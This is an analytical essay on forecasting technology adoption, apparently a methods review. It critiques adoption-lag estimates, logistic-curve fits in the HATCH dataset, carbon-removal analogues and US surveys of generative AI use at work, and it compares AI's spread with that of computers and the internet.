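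The starting dates for newer technologies mark different stages of development. Solar power starts from the first silicon cell in 1954, electric cars from a General Motors prototype in 1973, and 4G from its commercial launch in 2009. A separate timeline in WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* puts solar power's prototype in 1954 and its market introduction in 1983, and the same stages for wind power in 1957 and 1978. The lag estimates therefore count solar from its prototype but wind from its market introduction, which makes solar look 33 years slower (56 years against 23). The gap would be 12 years if both were counted from their prototypes and 4 years if both were counted from market introduction.

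Estimated lags also depend on what counts as a separate technology. Fink and colleagues treat 4G as new, although it could equally be a later version of the mobile phone. If it were treated that way and its lag counted from 1973, the mean would be 38 years instead of 2.

Both choices are difficult for AI. The table uses four possible starting points. It takes the end of 2022 as the date of arrival because WIPO reports that ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022. The last column applies an equal-weight composite of the mean lags for electricity (49 years), personal computers (14 years) and the internet (6 years), which is 23 years.

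| Starting point for AI | Lag to 2022 (years) | Average arrival predicted by the composite |
|---|---|---|
| 1956, the Dartmouth workshop that established AI as a field | 66 | 1979 |
| 2012, the success of the image-recognition network AlexNet | 10 | 2035 |
| 2017, the transformer design behind current language models | 5 | 2040 |
| 2022, the release of ChatGPT | 0 | 2045 |

An adoption lag of 66 years would make AI comparable to nineteenth-century steelmaking, while a lag of 5 years would make it comparable to the internet. A technology with the composite's lag of 23 years would have to have been invented around 1999 to arrive in 2022.

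The lags in the table measure the time to the first users, and none is an estimate from the model, so they do not belong on the same chart as the historical lags. WIPO's report nevertheless puts generative AI at the bottom of a chart of historical lags, citing the working paper, which contains no estimate for generative AI. A later post, *Does technology spread faster than ever before?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), sets 4G's lag of 2 years beside ChatGPT's 500 million users within months of launch. The 4G figure is an average arrival time in 32 countries, so it is not comparable with a number of users.

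A comparable estimate for generative AI will take years, because Comin and Hobijn required more than ten annual observations for each series, and ChatGPT will not have that many until the early 2030s.

### Extending the trend to AI

Adoption lags have clearly become shorter. Comin and Hobijn found that lags were 4.3 years shorter for each decade later a technology was invented, a trend they say "cannot go on forever". If it continued from the internet's lag of 6 years, the lag would reach zero for technologies invented around 1997.

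Fink and colleagues avoid negative predictions by assuming a constant percentage decline:

ln D = 4.350 − 0.0111 × (year of invention − 1820)

The predicted adoption lag falls by about 1.1% for each later year of invention. For a technology invented in 2022, the equation predicts a typical lag of about 8 years. The separate equation for technologies invented before 1990 predicts 11 years, and the one for later technologies predicts 1.6 years. Because the equations use the logarithm of the lag, they exclude 38 estimates with lags of zero or less, which are the fastest cases.

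The prediction of 1.6 years is by far the least reliable. It uses 90 country estimates but only three technologies, all of them mobile networks. The estimates can show how each network's spread varied by country, but they don't add examples of recent inventions. Average lags for young technologies also leave out the long lags of countries that have yet to adopt them.

The pre-1990 equation predicts lags of about 15 years for 2G, 13 for 3G and 12 for 4G, but the estimated mean lags are 8, 7 and 2 years. Technologies may now spread faster than the old trend implies, or the difference may result from measuring coverage instead of subscribers and dating these three technologies from their commercial launches. Re-estimating the three lags from subscriber numbers, and dating the older technologies from their own commercial launches, would help show which explanation is right.

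## HATCH: S-curves fitted to 130 technologies

The Historical Adoption of Technology dataset (HATCH) is more useful for studying how fast a technology's use grows after it arrives in a country, which is when an adoption lag ends. Its expanded version also includes the year each technology first went on sale and a set of features that a forecaster can compare across technologies, both of which CHAT lacks.

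A team led by Gregory Nemet at the University of Wisconsin–Madison released HATCH in October 2023. Greene, Nemet and colleagues describe it in *Technology Adoption* (2023) as time series on more than 200 technologies, from mobile phones to railways. The online record, *Historical Adoption of Technologies (HATCH) Dataset* (2023), lists version 1.0, which has few national figures, and version 1.5, which adds national series for many of the same technologies.

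*Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries* (Greene, Gidden and colleagues, 2026) starts from every national series with at least ten data points, which gives 5,990 series for 130 technologies and 228 countries. The list of technologies is broad and includes beer, gold, flush toilets, vaccines, nuclear weapons and podcasts. Coverage is uneven. The United States has data on 120 of the technologies, the median country has data on 23, and 42 technologies have data for only one country.

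HATCH uses one measure for each technology, so it avoids the overlapping series that inflate CHAT's total. But it still mixes extensive and intensive measures, because some series record market share and others record annual production, capacity or the number of units.

### Choosing analogues for carbon removal

Nemet's team built HATCH to help forecast carbon dioxide removal, the process of taking carbon dioxide out of the air and storing it. The world removes about two billion tonnes a year, almost all of it through forestry. Newer methods, such as machines that filter carbon dioxide from the air, account for about 0.1%. In scenarios that limit warming to 1.5 or 2 degrees, these newer methods grow by a factor of 1,300 on average by mid-century. They have almost no growth record, so the team used the records of other technologies.

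The 2023 study compared the historical growth of 148 technologies in 11 categories with the growth of carbon removal in climate scenarios, company plans and government targets. The La Follette School of Public Affairs' *Nemet’s work informs discussions on scaling of carbon removal technologies* (2023) reports that the growth needed to meet the temperature limits was at the high end of the historical range. Company announcements and government targets implied much faster growth than the historical record or the scenarios.

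Falling within the historical range is a weak test, because one exceptional technology can set its upper end. Counting how many technologies grew as fast as the target requires is more informative. Nemet, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration and upscaling*, come closer to such a count by comparing the growth needed to meet two international goals for 2030 with the growth rates of 181 technologies. Reaching 30 million tonnes a year, from 1.3 million in 2023, requires growth of 57% a year. They name four technologies that grew faster: magnetic data storage, mobile phones, lithium-ion batteries and internet traffic. Reaching 100 million tonnes requires 86% a year, and they name only lithium-ion batteries and internet traffic as faster. Starting from the 2.0 million tonnes they report for 2025, the required rates rise to 72% and 119%.

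The choice of analogue can matter more than anything else in such a forecast. *Modeling direct air carbon capture and storage*, by Edwards, Thomas and colleagues, estimates that air-filtering machines could remove up to 4.9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by mid-century if they spread like solar panels, but only 0.2 billion if they spread like natural gas pipelines. The estimates differ by a factor of about 25 even though the method also uses early signs of adoption. Reporting only the average of an equal mixture, about 2.5 billion tonnes, would hide that disagreement.

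Researchers have good reasons for preferring some analogues. Greene and colleagues, for example, suggest that air-filtering machines may have more in common with ammonia synthesis, a large industrial process, than with smart thermostats. This is a judgement about which features matter, and researchers can use the expanded dataset to test such judgements.

### The logistic curve

To compare technologies that have different units, Greene and colleagues fit the same S-shaped curve to every series:

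f(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here f(t) is the amount of the technology in use in year t. The curve has three parameters:

- L is the ceiling that use approaches.
- t₀ is the midpoint, the year in which use reaches half of the ceiling and stops accelerating.
- k is the steepness, which says how fast use moves towards the ceiling.

In any year, use grows at a rate of k(1 − f/L). When hardly anyone has the technology, f/L is close to zero, so the rate is about k. The rate falls to k/2 at the midpoint and approaches zero near the ceiling.

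The steepness is hard to picture, so Greene and colleagues convert it to a growth duration, the number of years the curve takes to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. The curve reaches 10% when e^(−k(t − t₀)) equals 9, which happens ln(9)/k years before the midpoint, and it reaches 90% the same number of years after the midpoint. The growth duration is therefore 2 ln(9)/k, or about 4.39/k. The median steepness in their final sample, 0.16, gives a growth duration of 27.5 years, and a steepness of 0.61 gives 7.2 years.

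The limits of 10% and 90% are a convention. Levinson points out in *The ‘b’s’ Knees* that different fields divide the logistic curve into stages at different points. If rapid growth is instead measured from the point of greatest acceleration (21% of the ceiling) to the point of greatest deceleration (79%), it lasts 16.5 years for the median series. Durations from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same limits.

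Growth duration also leaves out the height of the ceiling and the years before use reaches 10% of it, both of which a forecaster usually wants to know. A product that ends up in 20% of homes can have the same growth duration as one that ends up in 99%.

The carbon-removal comparison also has a problem, because growth slows along the curve. The goals for 2030 cover seven years at the beginning of growth, but Nemet, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Chapter 3 Technical Annex*, calculate each historical rate over a technology's whole series. A technology with a steepness of 0.5 grows by 65% a year at first, but by only 28% a year on average between 10% and 90% of its ceiling. The goals would probably look less exceptional beside the early years of other technologies. However, where HATCH has no global figure, Nemet and colleagues add up the countries it covers. This total jumps whenever another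 country's data begin, which raises the historical rate and makes the goals look less exceptional than they should.

### What the filter removes

A computer can fit a logistic curve to almost any data, so Greene and colleagues keep a series only if the curve accounts for at least 95% of its variation (R² ≥ 0.95) and has a steepness between 0 and 1. A negative steepness would mean decline, and a value above 1 would mean growth they consider implausibly fast.

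The tests leave 1,750 series from 112 technologies, or 29% of the original 5,990. The unedited manuscript that *Nature Communications* released before the final article also gives these figures as 1,555 out of 5,599, but its tables add up to 1,750 series, so 1,750 is the better figure.

The upper limit on steepness matters most for AI. A steepness of 1 corresponds to a growth duration of 4.4 years, so the filter removes any series in which a technology went from 10% to 90% of its ceiling faster than that. Some of these series will contain errors, such as a jump caused by a change of definition, but others may show real growth. A forecaster who uses only the filtered series cannot get a growth duration shorter than 4.4 years for AI, however they weight the donors. Greene and colleagues repeated their analysis with other limits on both R² and steepness, and anyone using HATCH for a fast-growing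 technology should do the same.

A high R² also does not guarantee that the ceiling is right. Early in a technology's life, the logistic curve is almost identical to exponential growth:

f(t) ≈ L e^(−kt₀) × e^(kt)

The data then determine only the product L e^(−kt₀), so a high ceiling with a late midpoint fits about as well as a low ceiling with an early one. Suppose that 1% of people use a product in its first year and that the steepness k is 0.5. Four years later, the share is 6.9% if the ceiling is 100% and 6.6% if the ceiling is 50%. Most surveys could not detect the difference. This is a reason to take the ceiling for AI from some other source instead of fitting it to the first few years of data.

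### When use does not follow an S-curve

The low share of series that pass the filter recalls an older objection to fitting S-curves. The first of the five facts that Comin and colleagues reported in 2006 is that technologies do not spread along a logistic curve when researchers measure how intensively people use them. Comin and Mestieri explain why the curve often fitted the series in an early version of CHAT poorly.

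They began with 5,678 series. In 1,291 the data covered only the late stages of growth, so they could not fit a curve at all, and in another 466 a newer technology was replacing the old one. Of the remaining 3,921, they judged 2,084 to be poor fits:

- In 1,098 cases the ceiling kept rising, as with cars, televisions and personal computers.
- In 454 cases the estimated speed was negative although nothing was replacing the technology. In Tanzania, for example, the population grew faster than the number of cars.
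- In 336 cases the curve put the technology's arrival implausibly late.
- In 202 cases it put the arrival before the technology's invention.

(The four groups add up to 2,090, so a few series may belong to more than one.)

More than half of the poor fits are therefore technologies with rising ceilings. Without this group, the share of poor fits falls from 53% to 25%. Whether these technologies count as failures depends on the purpose of the fit. A logistic curve can follow the number of televisions closely for 40 years and pass a test based on R². But if households later buy second and third sets, the fitted ceiling L is only the level at which the data happened to flatten.

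The two projects' results are also more similar than their conclusions suggest. Comin and Mestieri found acceptable logistic curves in 1,837 of their 5,678 series, or 32%, close to the 29% that passed the HATCH filter, although the tests were different. They responded by building another model, the one behind the adoption lags, while Greene and colleagues kept the series that fit. Greene and colleagues argue that the logistic is the most common curve in research on technology diffusion, and that the filter makes the remaining series comparable because all of them follow an S-shape. This is a fair defence of their comparison between technologies, but it doesn't help a forecaster who has to decide whether a new technology will follow an S-curve at all.

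To check their results, Greene and colleagues compared 26 technologies with an earlier study and found the same median growth rate, 8% a year. Controlling for the number of data points in each series did not change how the main numerical features related to speed. They also repeated the analysis with the Gompertz curve, an S-curve that grows fastest at about 37% of its ceiling and then slows more gradually.

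Steepness figures from Gompertz and logistic curves cannot be compared directly. A Gompertz curve takes about 3.08/c years to go from 10% to 90%, where c is its growth constant. A value of 0.16 therefore means 19 years on a Gompertz curve and 27.5 on a logistic one. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) uses Gompertz curves and reports a higher growth constant for language models than for any other technology it covers. Language models are still at an early stage, when the ceiling is hard to estimate from the data, so the high constant is better evidence of a fast start than of a short growth duration.

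Support for the logistic curve is stronger where records are good. In *Technological progress at national level*, Tankwa, Vasquez Bassat and colleagues (2025) analysed 27 technology datasets with good coverage of years and regions, and concluded that the logistic is a robust and simple description of adoption. They also found that adoption often grows more slowly in countries that start early than in those that follow. A composite for the United States should use the donor technologies' histories in leading countries, because a median across all countries would probably rise too fast.

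Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, recommends treating S-curves as regularities in past data, not as causes or universal laws. For AI, the choice of outcome therefore matters. The share of people who use AI cannot exceed 100%, so a logistic curve is a reasonable starting point. The computing that AI systems use has no such limit, so a fitted ceiling would mean little.

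### Which features go with speed

Greene and colleagues collected ten characteristics for each technology. Four are numerical: the year of first commercialisation, the price of one unit, the weight of material per dollar of value, and how long a unit lasts. The table converts their results to more familiar steps. The last two columns give the share of variation in steepness that each characteristic explains by itself, first across all series and then across technologies, using one median value per technology.

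| Feature | Change in steepness | Explained, all series | Explained, technology medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercialised ten years later | +0.02 | 27% | 18% |
| Ten times the unit price | −0.02 | 7% | 7% |
| Ten times the material per dollar | −0.04 | 7% | 18% |
| Ten times the lifetime | −0.09 | 6% | 7% |

(The manuscript's figure legend labels the underlying slopes as p-values, but three of them are negative, which a p-value cannot be.)

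Newer, cheaper, lighter and shorter-lived technologies spread faster. Simple technologies also spread faster than complex ones, standardised technologies faster than customised ones, and technologies that need no feedstock faster than those that do. Technologies that replaced an existing one spread more slowly than those that did not, the opposite of what Greene and colleagues expected.

The result for adopters is less stable. Median steepness was 0.22 for technologies that individuals adopt, 0.16 for those that firms adopt and 0.12 for those that both adopt. But individuals mostly buy cheap things, and when Greene and colleagues compared technologies of the same unit price, individuals adopted more slowly than firms. Among technologies that mainly firms adopt, the study found no link between adoption speed and price, material use or lifetime, so these three features are of little help in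 forecasting how businesses will adopt AI.

A country's characteristics mattered less than the technology's. A measure of state capacity explained only 2% of the variation in speed, and research and development spending had no significant relationship with speed.

The strongest feature, the year of commercialisation, also has problems. Greene and colleagues report that median steepness rose from 0.10 for the earliest technology (1743) to 0.61 for the latest (2011), which shortens growth duration from 44 years to 7.2, but these are the extremes of the sample. A regression line passes through the averages of its data, here roughly the year 1900 and a steepness of 0.23. Rising by 0.002 a year, the line reaches only about 0.45 in 2011, or a growth duration of about ten years. It also gives a negative steepness for 1743, so a straight line cannot be right for the whole period. Greene and colleagues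 find that a curve fits better.

Recent technologies are also scarce. Three-quarters of the series with a known date belong to technologies commercialised by 1936. The newer ones vary more around the trend, and the data may exaggerate their speed, because a technology from 2011 has had little time to show a long, slow rise. Controlling for the length of each series addresses only part of this problem.

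### What the 32% ceiling means for weighting donors

Greene and colleagues also combined features with each other and with characteristics of countries, but no combination they tested explained more than 32% of the variation in steepness. They suggest that better knowledge of the features can help to identify analogues for young technologies, which is what a forecaster wants to do when weighting donors by similarity. The 32% maximum leaves limited room for such weighting to improve forecasts of steepness.

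Features that explain 32% of the variance reduce the typical error by 18% compared with predicting the average speed every time, because the typical error is proportional to the square root of the unexplained variance (√0.68 ≈ 0.82). The year alone explains 27%, which reduces the error by about 15%, so the other features together add very little. Product characteristics were also of little help in the test on consumer electronics.

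Even 18% is probably optimistic for a new technology. Greene and colleagues measured how well their equations fit the technologies used to estimate them, and predictions for other technologies are usually worse. The 1,750 series are also far from independent, because they cover only 112 technologies and all the series for a technology share the same features. A fairer test would leave out every series for one technology at a time and predict their steepness from the other technologies.

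The ceiling can also be read more favourably, because part of the variation comes from differences between countries adopting the same technology, which no feature of the technology could explain. The analysis also used simple linear equations, each with at most one categorical feature. More flexible methods might reveal patterns that these equations missed, though 112 technologies is a small sample for this.

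Synthetic control has a more basic problem, because a weighted average of donors can't have a later commercialisation date than the latest donor. The latest date in HATCH is 2011, so if AI's date is 2022, AI falls outside the donors' range on the feature that best predicts speed. Matching on that feature alone would put all the weight on the newest technologies, whose curves are the least certain.

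The forecaster also has to decide what to average. Two equally weighted donors with steepness values of 0.10 and 0.61, the ends of the range, have growth durations of 44 and 7.2 years, which average about 26 years. Their average steepness is 0.355, which implies a growth duration of only 12 years. Synthetic control averages the donors' values year by year, which produces a third result, a curve that rises quickly at first and then slowly. This method stays closest to the donors' actual histories, as long as the forecaster first expresses each donor's values as a share of that donor's ceiling.

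### Coding AI on the same features

None of the 130 technologies is AI, so a forecaster has to decide which category AI belongs in for each feature. Most of these choices depend on whether "AI" means a chatbot on a phone or the whole system of models, data centres and business software. The table shows the median growth duration of the HATCH series in each category, calculated from the medians that Greene and colleagues report.

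| Feature | Code for a chatbot | Median duration (years) | Code for the wider system | Median duration (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector | Digitalisation | 17 | Infrastructure | 55 |
| Adopters | Individuals | 20 | Individuals and firms | 37 |
| Complexity | Simple | 23 | Complex | 37 |
| Customisation | Standardised | 23 | Customised | 40 |
| Replaces an existing technology | No | 20 | Yes | 34 |
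| Needs a feedstock | No | 26 | Yes | 37 |

Every choice in the chatbot column gives a shorter duration than its counterpart. Forecasters could defend either the faster or the slower codes, depending on how quickly they expect AI to spread. Some codes are doubtful even after the forecaster has chosen a definition. For example, a chatbot is simple to use but extremely complex to build. It replaces some uses of search engines but also has uses that had no predecessor. Whether AI needs a feedstock depends on whether electricity or training data counts as one.

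The numerical features are no easier to assign:

- **Price.** The unit could be a $20 monthly subscription or a $1 billion data centre. The slope in HATCH implies a difference of about 0.18 in steepness between them, more than the median steepness of all the series. A free chatbot cannot go into the equation at all, because zero has no logarithm.
- **Material use.** Software weighs nothing, which causes the same problem, while the chips and buildings that run it weigh a great deal.
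- **Lifetime.** A company may replace a model after six months and keep the building that houses it for 30 years. This changes the predicted steepness by about 0.16.
- **Year of commercialisation.** WIPO's *How Do Technologies Diffuse?* (2026) uses the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 as its example of rapid adoption. But companies were already selling AI programs known as expert systems in the 1980s. The straight-line trend gives a growth duration of about 9 years for a technology from 2022 and 11 years for one from 1982.

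The date therefore affects the forecast less than the other choices do, at least with a straight-line trend. The choice of method matters more, since the trend gives about 9 years for a technology from 2022, while the median digital series took 17. The middle half of the digital series took between 13 and 21 years, but this range is narrow partly because the same few technologies appear in many countries. Mobile phones and household internet access have series for more than ten countries each. Home computers, social media and podcasts, which might be equally good precedents, have series for fewer than ten.

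The choice of what to forecast determines some of these codes. For the share of people who use a chatbot, the price is what a user pays and the adopters are individuals. For the share of companies that have rebuilt a process around AI, the adopters are firms and the technology is at least partly customised. If a code is still unclear, the forecaster can calculate and report results for both values. The forecaster should also fix the codes before calculating the durations, since anyone who has seen the table knows which codes produce a fast forecast.

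## United States household and workplace series beside surveys of AI use

The shares of Americans who had a telephone, a computer or the internet in earlier years are natural donors for forecasting the share of people who use AI. A familiar chart collects many of these series, and several surveys now provide a comparable series for AI. Whether AI looks ordinary or exceptional beside the older technologies depends heavily on the start date chosen for each technology and on what counts as use.

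### The household chart and its sources

Horace Dediu, a technology analyst who writes the blog Asymco, assembled an early version of the data. In *When will smartphones reach saturation in the US* (2012), Dediu plotted how long various technologies took to reach half of US households and compared them with the smartphone, which about half of US consumers then owned. Dediu expected smartphones to level off between 2017 and 2019, at more than 80% of individuals or closer to 100% of households. Tech Brew's *Tech Adoption Rates Keep Getting Steeper* (2019) puts ownership near 85% among urban and suburban users by the end of 2019, so the forecast for individuals was about right.

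Our World in Data later traced Dediu's sources and rebuilt the dataset from them. Its *Share of United States households using specific technologies* (2026) lists 16 sources, including economic histories of American consumers, Pew Research Center polls and a newspaper graphic based on Census Bureau data. The dataset's title credits Comin and Hobijn's 2004 work, but the list omits it. The data end in 2019, before the spread of generative AI. The Geography of Transport Systems' *US Household Penetration of Telecommunications, 1920-2025* extends some of the series. By 2025, 20% of households still had a landline and 98% had a mobile phone.

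The dataset has values for only three years before 1900 (1860, 1880 and 1890). For dishwashers, dryers, freezers, microwaves, refrigerators and washing machines, it uses Census Bureau figures for 1992 to 2011 and an economics paper for earlier years, so a jump between 1991 and 1992 may come from the change of source. Recent technologies have gaps too. *Internet and Computer Use Studies and Data Files*, from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, lists reports on home computers and the internet from 1995, 1998, 1999, 2000, 2002, 2004 and 2007. Anyone who draws a straight line between two surveys is assuming steady growth in the years between them.

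People usually cite the chart as evidence that technologies now spread faster. Tech Brew uses it to report that the car took 74 years to go from around 10% to 90% of households, the telephone 66, the stove 54 and colour television 19. The growth durations used for HATCH are measured from 10% to 90% of a fitted ceiling instead, so a product that levels off at 80% of households has a growth duration but never reaches Tech Brew's 90% endpoint. The choice of endpoints also affects the figure for a single technology. DataHub's *Technology Adoption Rates in the United States*, a copy of part of the same data, gives the telephone roughly 80 years from early use to near-saturation, compared with Tech Brew's 66.

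### What each line counts

The chart's title refers to households, but at least 14 of its 45 lines measure something other than households. The table follows the definitions in Our World in Data's *Technology Diffusion (Comin and Hobijn (2004) and others)*.

| Unit | Lines |
|---|---|
| Households or homes | Running water, electricity, landlines, cars, televisions, computers, internet access and others |
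| Adults | Smartphones, tablets, e-book readers, social media |
| People aged 12 or over | Podcasts (anyone who has ever listened to one) |
| People aged 15 or over | Amazon Prime |
| Cars | Automatic transmission, power steering, disc brakes, radial tyres, electronic ignition |
| Other equipment and institutions | Pollution controls on boilers, container ports, a payment system for banks |

Several appliance series, including those for microwaves and vacuum cleaners, are defined only as "diffusion rates" in the US economy. Electricity, washing machines, refrigerators and computers each appear twice under different names, so a forecaster who gave every line equal weight would count them twice. One electricity series originally measured the share of the population with access. Because that share was 100%, Our World in Data assumed that all households had access too.

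DataHub's copy covers seven technologies and keeps only the year, the technology and the percentage. It lists smartphones beside telephones, but its data columns don't show that the original counts smartphones by adult and telephones by household.

### Surveys that give AI a comparable line

The longest regular series on generative AI comes from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. In August 2024 they added questions about the technology to the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64, and they have repeated the survey every quarter since (*The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, 2025).

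Employed people answer the question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and a second question about use outside their job. People without a job answer a single question about any use. Bick, Blandin and Deming report the results for work in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026) and the results for any purpose in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026). The last row comes from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, the project's public website.

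| Survey | Use for work (% of employed adults) | Use for any purpose (% of adults 18–64) |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 33.3 | 44.6 |
| Q4 2024 | 31.0 | 46.3 |
| Q1 2025 | 32.7 | 48.0 |
| Q2 2025 | 35.1 | 51.9 |
| Q3 2025 | 37.4 | 54.5 |
| Q4 2025 | 40.7 | 55.9 |
| Q1 2026 | 43.4 | 57.9 |
| Q2 2026 (May) | 45.2 | 61.8 |
| Q3 2026 (August) | 40.5 | 60.8 |

The newest reading for AI use at work is almost five points below the May 2026 figure of 45% that most commentary uses. The nine surveys had over 40,000 respondents in total, or roughly 4,400 each, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. A summer lull is also an unconvincing explanation, because use at work rose in the third quarter of 2025. The sample may have changed, or some workers may have stopped using AI. Until there are more readings, a forecaster should calculate any comparison with both figures.

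Other surveys give different levels because they ask different questions. When the polling company Gallup surveyed 23,717 employees in February 2026, half had used AI at work at some point in the year and 28% used it daily or weekly (Tom's Hardware, *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*). A two-year study involving Gallup found the same 28% for weekly use in October (Chalfant, 2026, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*). The highest figure is from CCIA, an association of technology companies, which found that 75% of adults have used generative AI and 30% use it every day (Wham, 2026, *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI*).

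Surveys of businesses give much lower figures. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, found that about 18% of firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, when about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. The business figure counts each firm once, whether it has five employees or 50,000. The business series also has a break because the Census Bureau changed its question. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, report that 10% of businesses used AI to produce goods or services in October 2025. The Bureau then began asking about AI in any business function, and the share was 17% in November and 24% by October 2026. If the two series were joined without an adjustment, the seven-point rise between October and November 2025 would look like sudden growth, though most of it came from the new question.

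For countries other than the United States, the widest comparison uses data from a single company. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) analysed a million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. For more than 150 countries, it divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means that use is in proportion to population. Israel scored 7, Singapore 4.57, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Like CHAT's standardised scores, the index ranks countries but contains no growth path to forecast from. It also misses people who use other companies' models.

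### When the clock starts

Esposito and Zhang compare AI with earlier technologies at the same age, counted from what they call the first usable product: an electricity line from Niagara in 1896, the first mass-market personal computers in 1977, the commercial internet in 1995, and GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in February 2019. AI was seven years old by this count when 45% of workers used it. The internet reached 42% of workers in 2001, at age six, and computers reached 46% in 1993, at age 16. Esposito and Zhang conclude that AI's spread at work has been "fast but not without precedent".

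Appel and colleagues instead describe AI's adoption speed as "unprecedented". They cite Gallup's finding that the share of employees using AI at work doubled from 20% to 40% in two years, and say the internet took around five years to reach an adoption level that AI reached in two.

The two papers disagree mainly because they count from different starting dates. Both compare AI with the internet using the work of Bick, Blandin and Deming, whose first survey found 45% of adults using generative AI in August 2024. That was less than two years after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, but five and a half years after GPT-2. Measured from GPT-2, AI took about as long as the internet to reach that level of use.

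The same choice exists for computers. For both computers and AI, Esposito and Zhang also date a breakthrough and a mass standard. The table shows how long AI took to reach 45% of workers, in May 2026, and how long computers took to reach 46%, in 1993, measured from the same kind of event for both.

| Clock starts at | AI | Years | Computers | Years | Computers' time relative to AI's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
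| Breakthrough | AlexNet, 2012 | 13.5 | Microprocessor, 1971 | 22 | 1.6 times |
| First usable product | GPT-2, 2019 | 7.3 | First mass-market PCs, 1977 | 16 | 2.2 times |
| Mass standard | ChatGPT, 2022 | 3.5 | IBM PC, 1981 | 12 | 3.4 times |

AI spread faster than computers by all three measures of elapsed time, so that conclusion is reasonably safe, but how much faster is uncertain. According to the tracker's website, generative AI reached similar levels of use at work in a third of the time personal computers took, which agrees only with the last row.

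The comparison with the internet is less reliable because 1995 is hard to classify. By the start date used for adoption lags, the internet was already 12 years old in 1995, but that was roughly when companies opened it to ordinary customers. ChatGPT opened language models to ordinary customers, while GPT-2 mainly interested researchers and programmers. ChatGPT is therefore the better counterpart to 1995 when the outcome is use by ordinary workers. Counting from ChatGPT, AI took three and a half years to pass a level that the internet only approached after six. GPT-2 is easier to defend as a counterpart to the computers of 1977, which hobbyists bought well before most offices did.

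### Comparing the pace without a starting date

A forecaster can avoid choosing a date by comparing how fast each technology grew once a substantial share of workers used it. The table uses workplace figures that Esposito and Zhang collected. The last column expresses each rise as a growth duration, assuming a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. The duration is 4.39/k, where the steepness k is the change in ln(s/(1 − s)) divided by the number of years, and s is the share of workers.

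| Technology at work | Period | Rise in share | Points per year | Implied growth duration (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 1984–1993 | 25% to 46% | 2.3 | 42 |
| Internet | 1997–2001 | 16% to 42% | 6.5 | 13 |
| Internet | 1997–2003 | 16% to 42% | 4.3 | 20 |
| Generative AI | August 2024–May 2026 | 33% to 45% | 6.8 | 15 |
| Generative AI | August 2024–August 2026 | 33% to 41% | 3.6 | 28 |

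Up to May 2026, AI was growing about as fast as the internet had and three times as fast as computers. Adding the August reading almost doubles the implied duration for AI, from 15 years to 28. The internet figures have a similar weakness because they jump from 26% of workers in 2000 to 42% in 2001 and are still at 42% in 2003, which may partly reflect a change in the survey.

The case for unprecedented speed therefore depends on what happened before August 2024. Measured from ChatGPT's release, the share of workers using AI rose from almost zero to a third in under two years, while the internet had reached only 16% after about two. The tracker did not exist during those months, so the most unusual part of AI's curve has the fewest measurements.

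### Fitting a curve to a short series

*Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* makes a more formal comparison. It fits Gompertz curves to language models, mobile phones, fixed broadband, electric vehicles and personal computers, and reports that language models had "hyper-growth" without the usual slow start. The curve is:

L(t) = A e^(−B e^(−Ct))

A is the ceiling, B shifts the curve in time and C is the growth constant. For language models, B is 0.927 and C is 1.31.

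For each year from 2020 to 2024, the series for language models adds up the speakers of every language that at least one openly available conversational model covers, whether or not they use one. The first of these models to cover Hindi, for example, adds all Hindi speakers to the total at once. People who speak two covered languages count twice. The series is therefore closer to the mobile-coverage figures behind the 3G and 4G adoption lags than to a count of subscribers. The curve also flattens early, because the languages still missing after the first few releases tend to have few speakers.

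The growth constants are not speeds per calendar year either, because the researchers rescaled time in each series before fitting, subtracting the average year and dividing by the standard deviation of the years. That standard deviation is about 1.4 years for five annual values and about 8.7 years for 30. A constant of 1.31 therefore means going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling in about 3 years in the short series, but about 20 years in the long one. Rescaling makes the shapes of the curves easier to compare, but it removes the difference in speed that a forecaster wants to know.

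The choice of years may also explain the missing slow start. After rescaling, B depends on how far the technology had spread by the middle of its own series. A series that began in 2010 would include a decade with few or no conversational models of this kind, so the fitted curve would show a long slow phase. The fit is also loose, with an R² of 0.866, below the 0.95 threshold that Greene and colleagues set for HATCH.

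The tracker counts actual users, but its two-year series is also too short to determine a ceiling, and a curve fitted to it can describe little beyond the recent pace of adoption. Two logistic curves, one with a ceiling of 100% of workers and the other with a ceiling of 60%, can both pass through the readings for August 2024 and May 2026. Between those dates they never differ by more than one percentage point, which is less than the survey's fluctuation from quarter to quarter. By May 2030, the first curve reaches 72% of workers and the second 58%.

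### Any use, weekly use and hours of use

The historical surveys recorded whether employed adults used a computer at work. The closest AI equivalent is the tracker's question about using generative AI for one's job, but a yes to each question may reflect very different amounts of use. A clerk who used a computer at work in 1984 probably did so most days, whereas someone today can answer yes after asking a chatbot one work question a month.

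Under stricter definitions, AI use corresponds to earlier years of computer use. The table gives the year in which the same share of workers used a computer, estimated by linear interpolation between the 1984, 1989 and 1993 surveys. The figure for AI use in the past week comes from The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which uses data from the same tracker.

| Measure of AI use at work | Share of workers | Matching year for computers |
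|---|---|---|
| Any use, tracker, May 2026 | 45% | 1993 |
| Any use, tracker, August 2026 | 41% | 1991 |
| Use in the past week, tracker, Q2 2026 | 39% | 1990 |
| Daily or weekly use, Gallup, February 2026 | 28% | 1985 |

The match varies by eight years across the rows, even though they all describe American workers in 2026. The two weekly figures differ by 11 percentage points, perhaps because the tracker's question is about a particular week and Gallup's is about people's habits.

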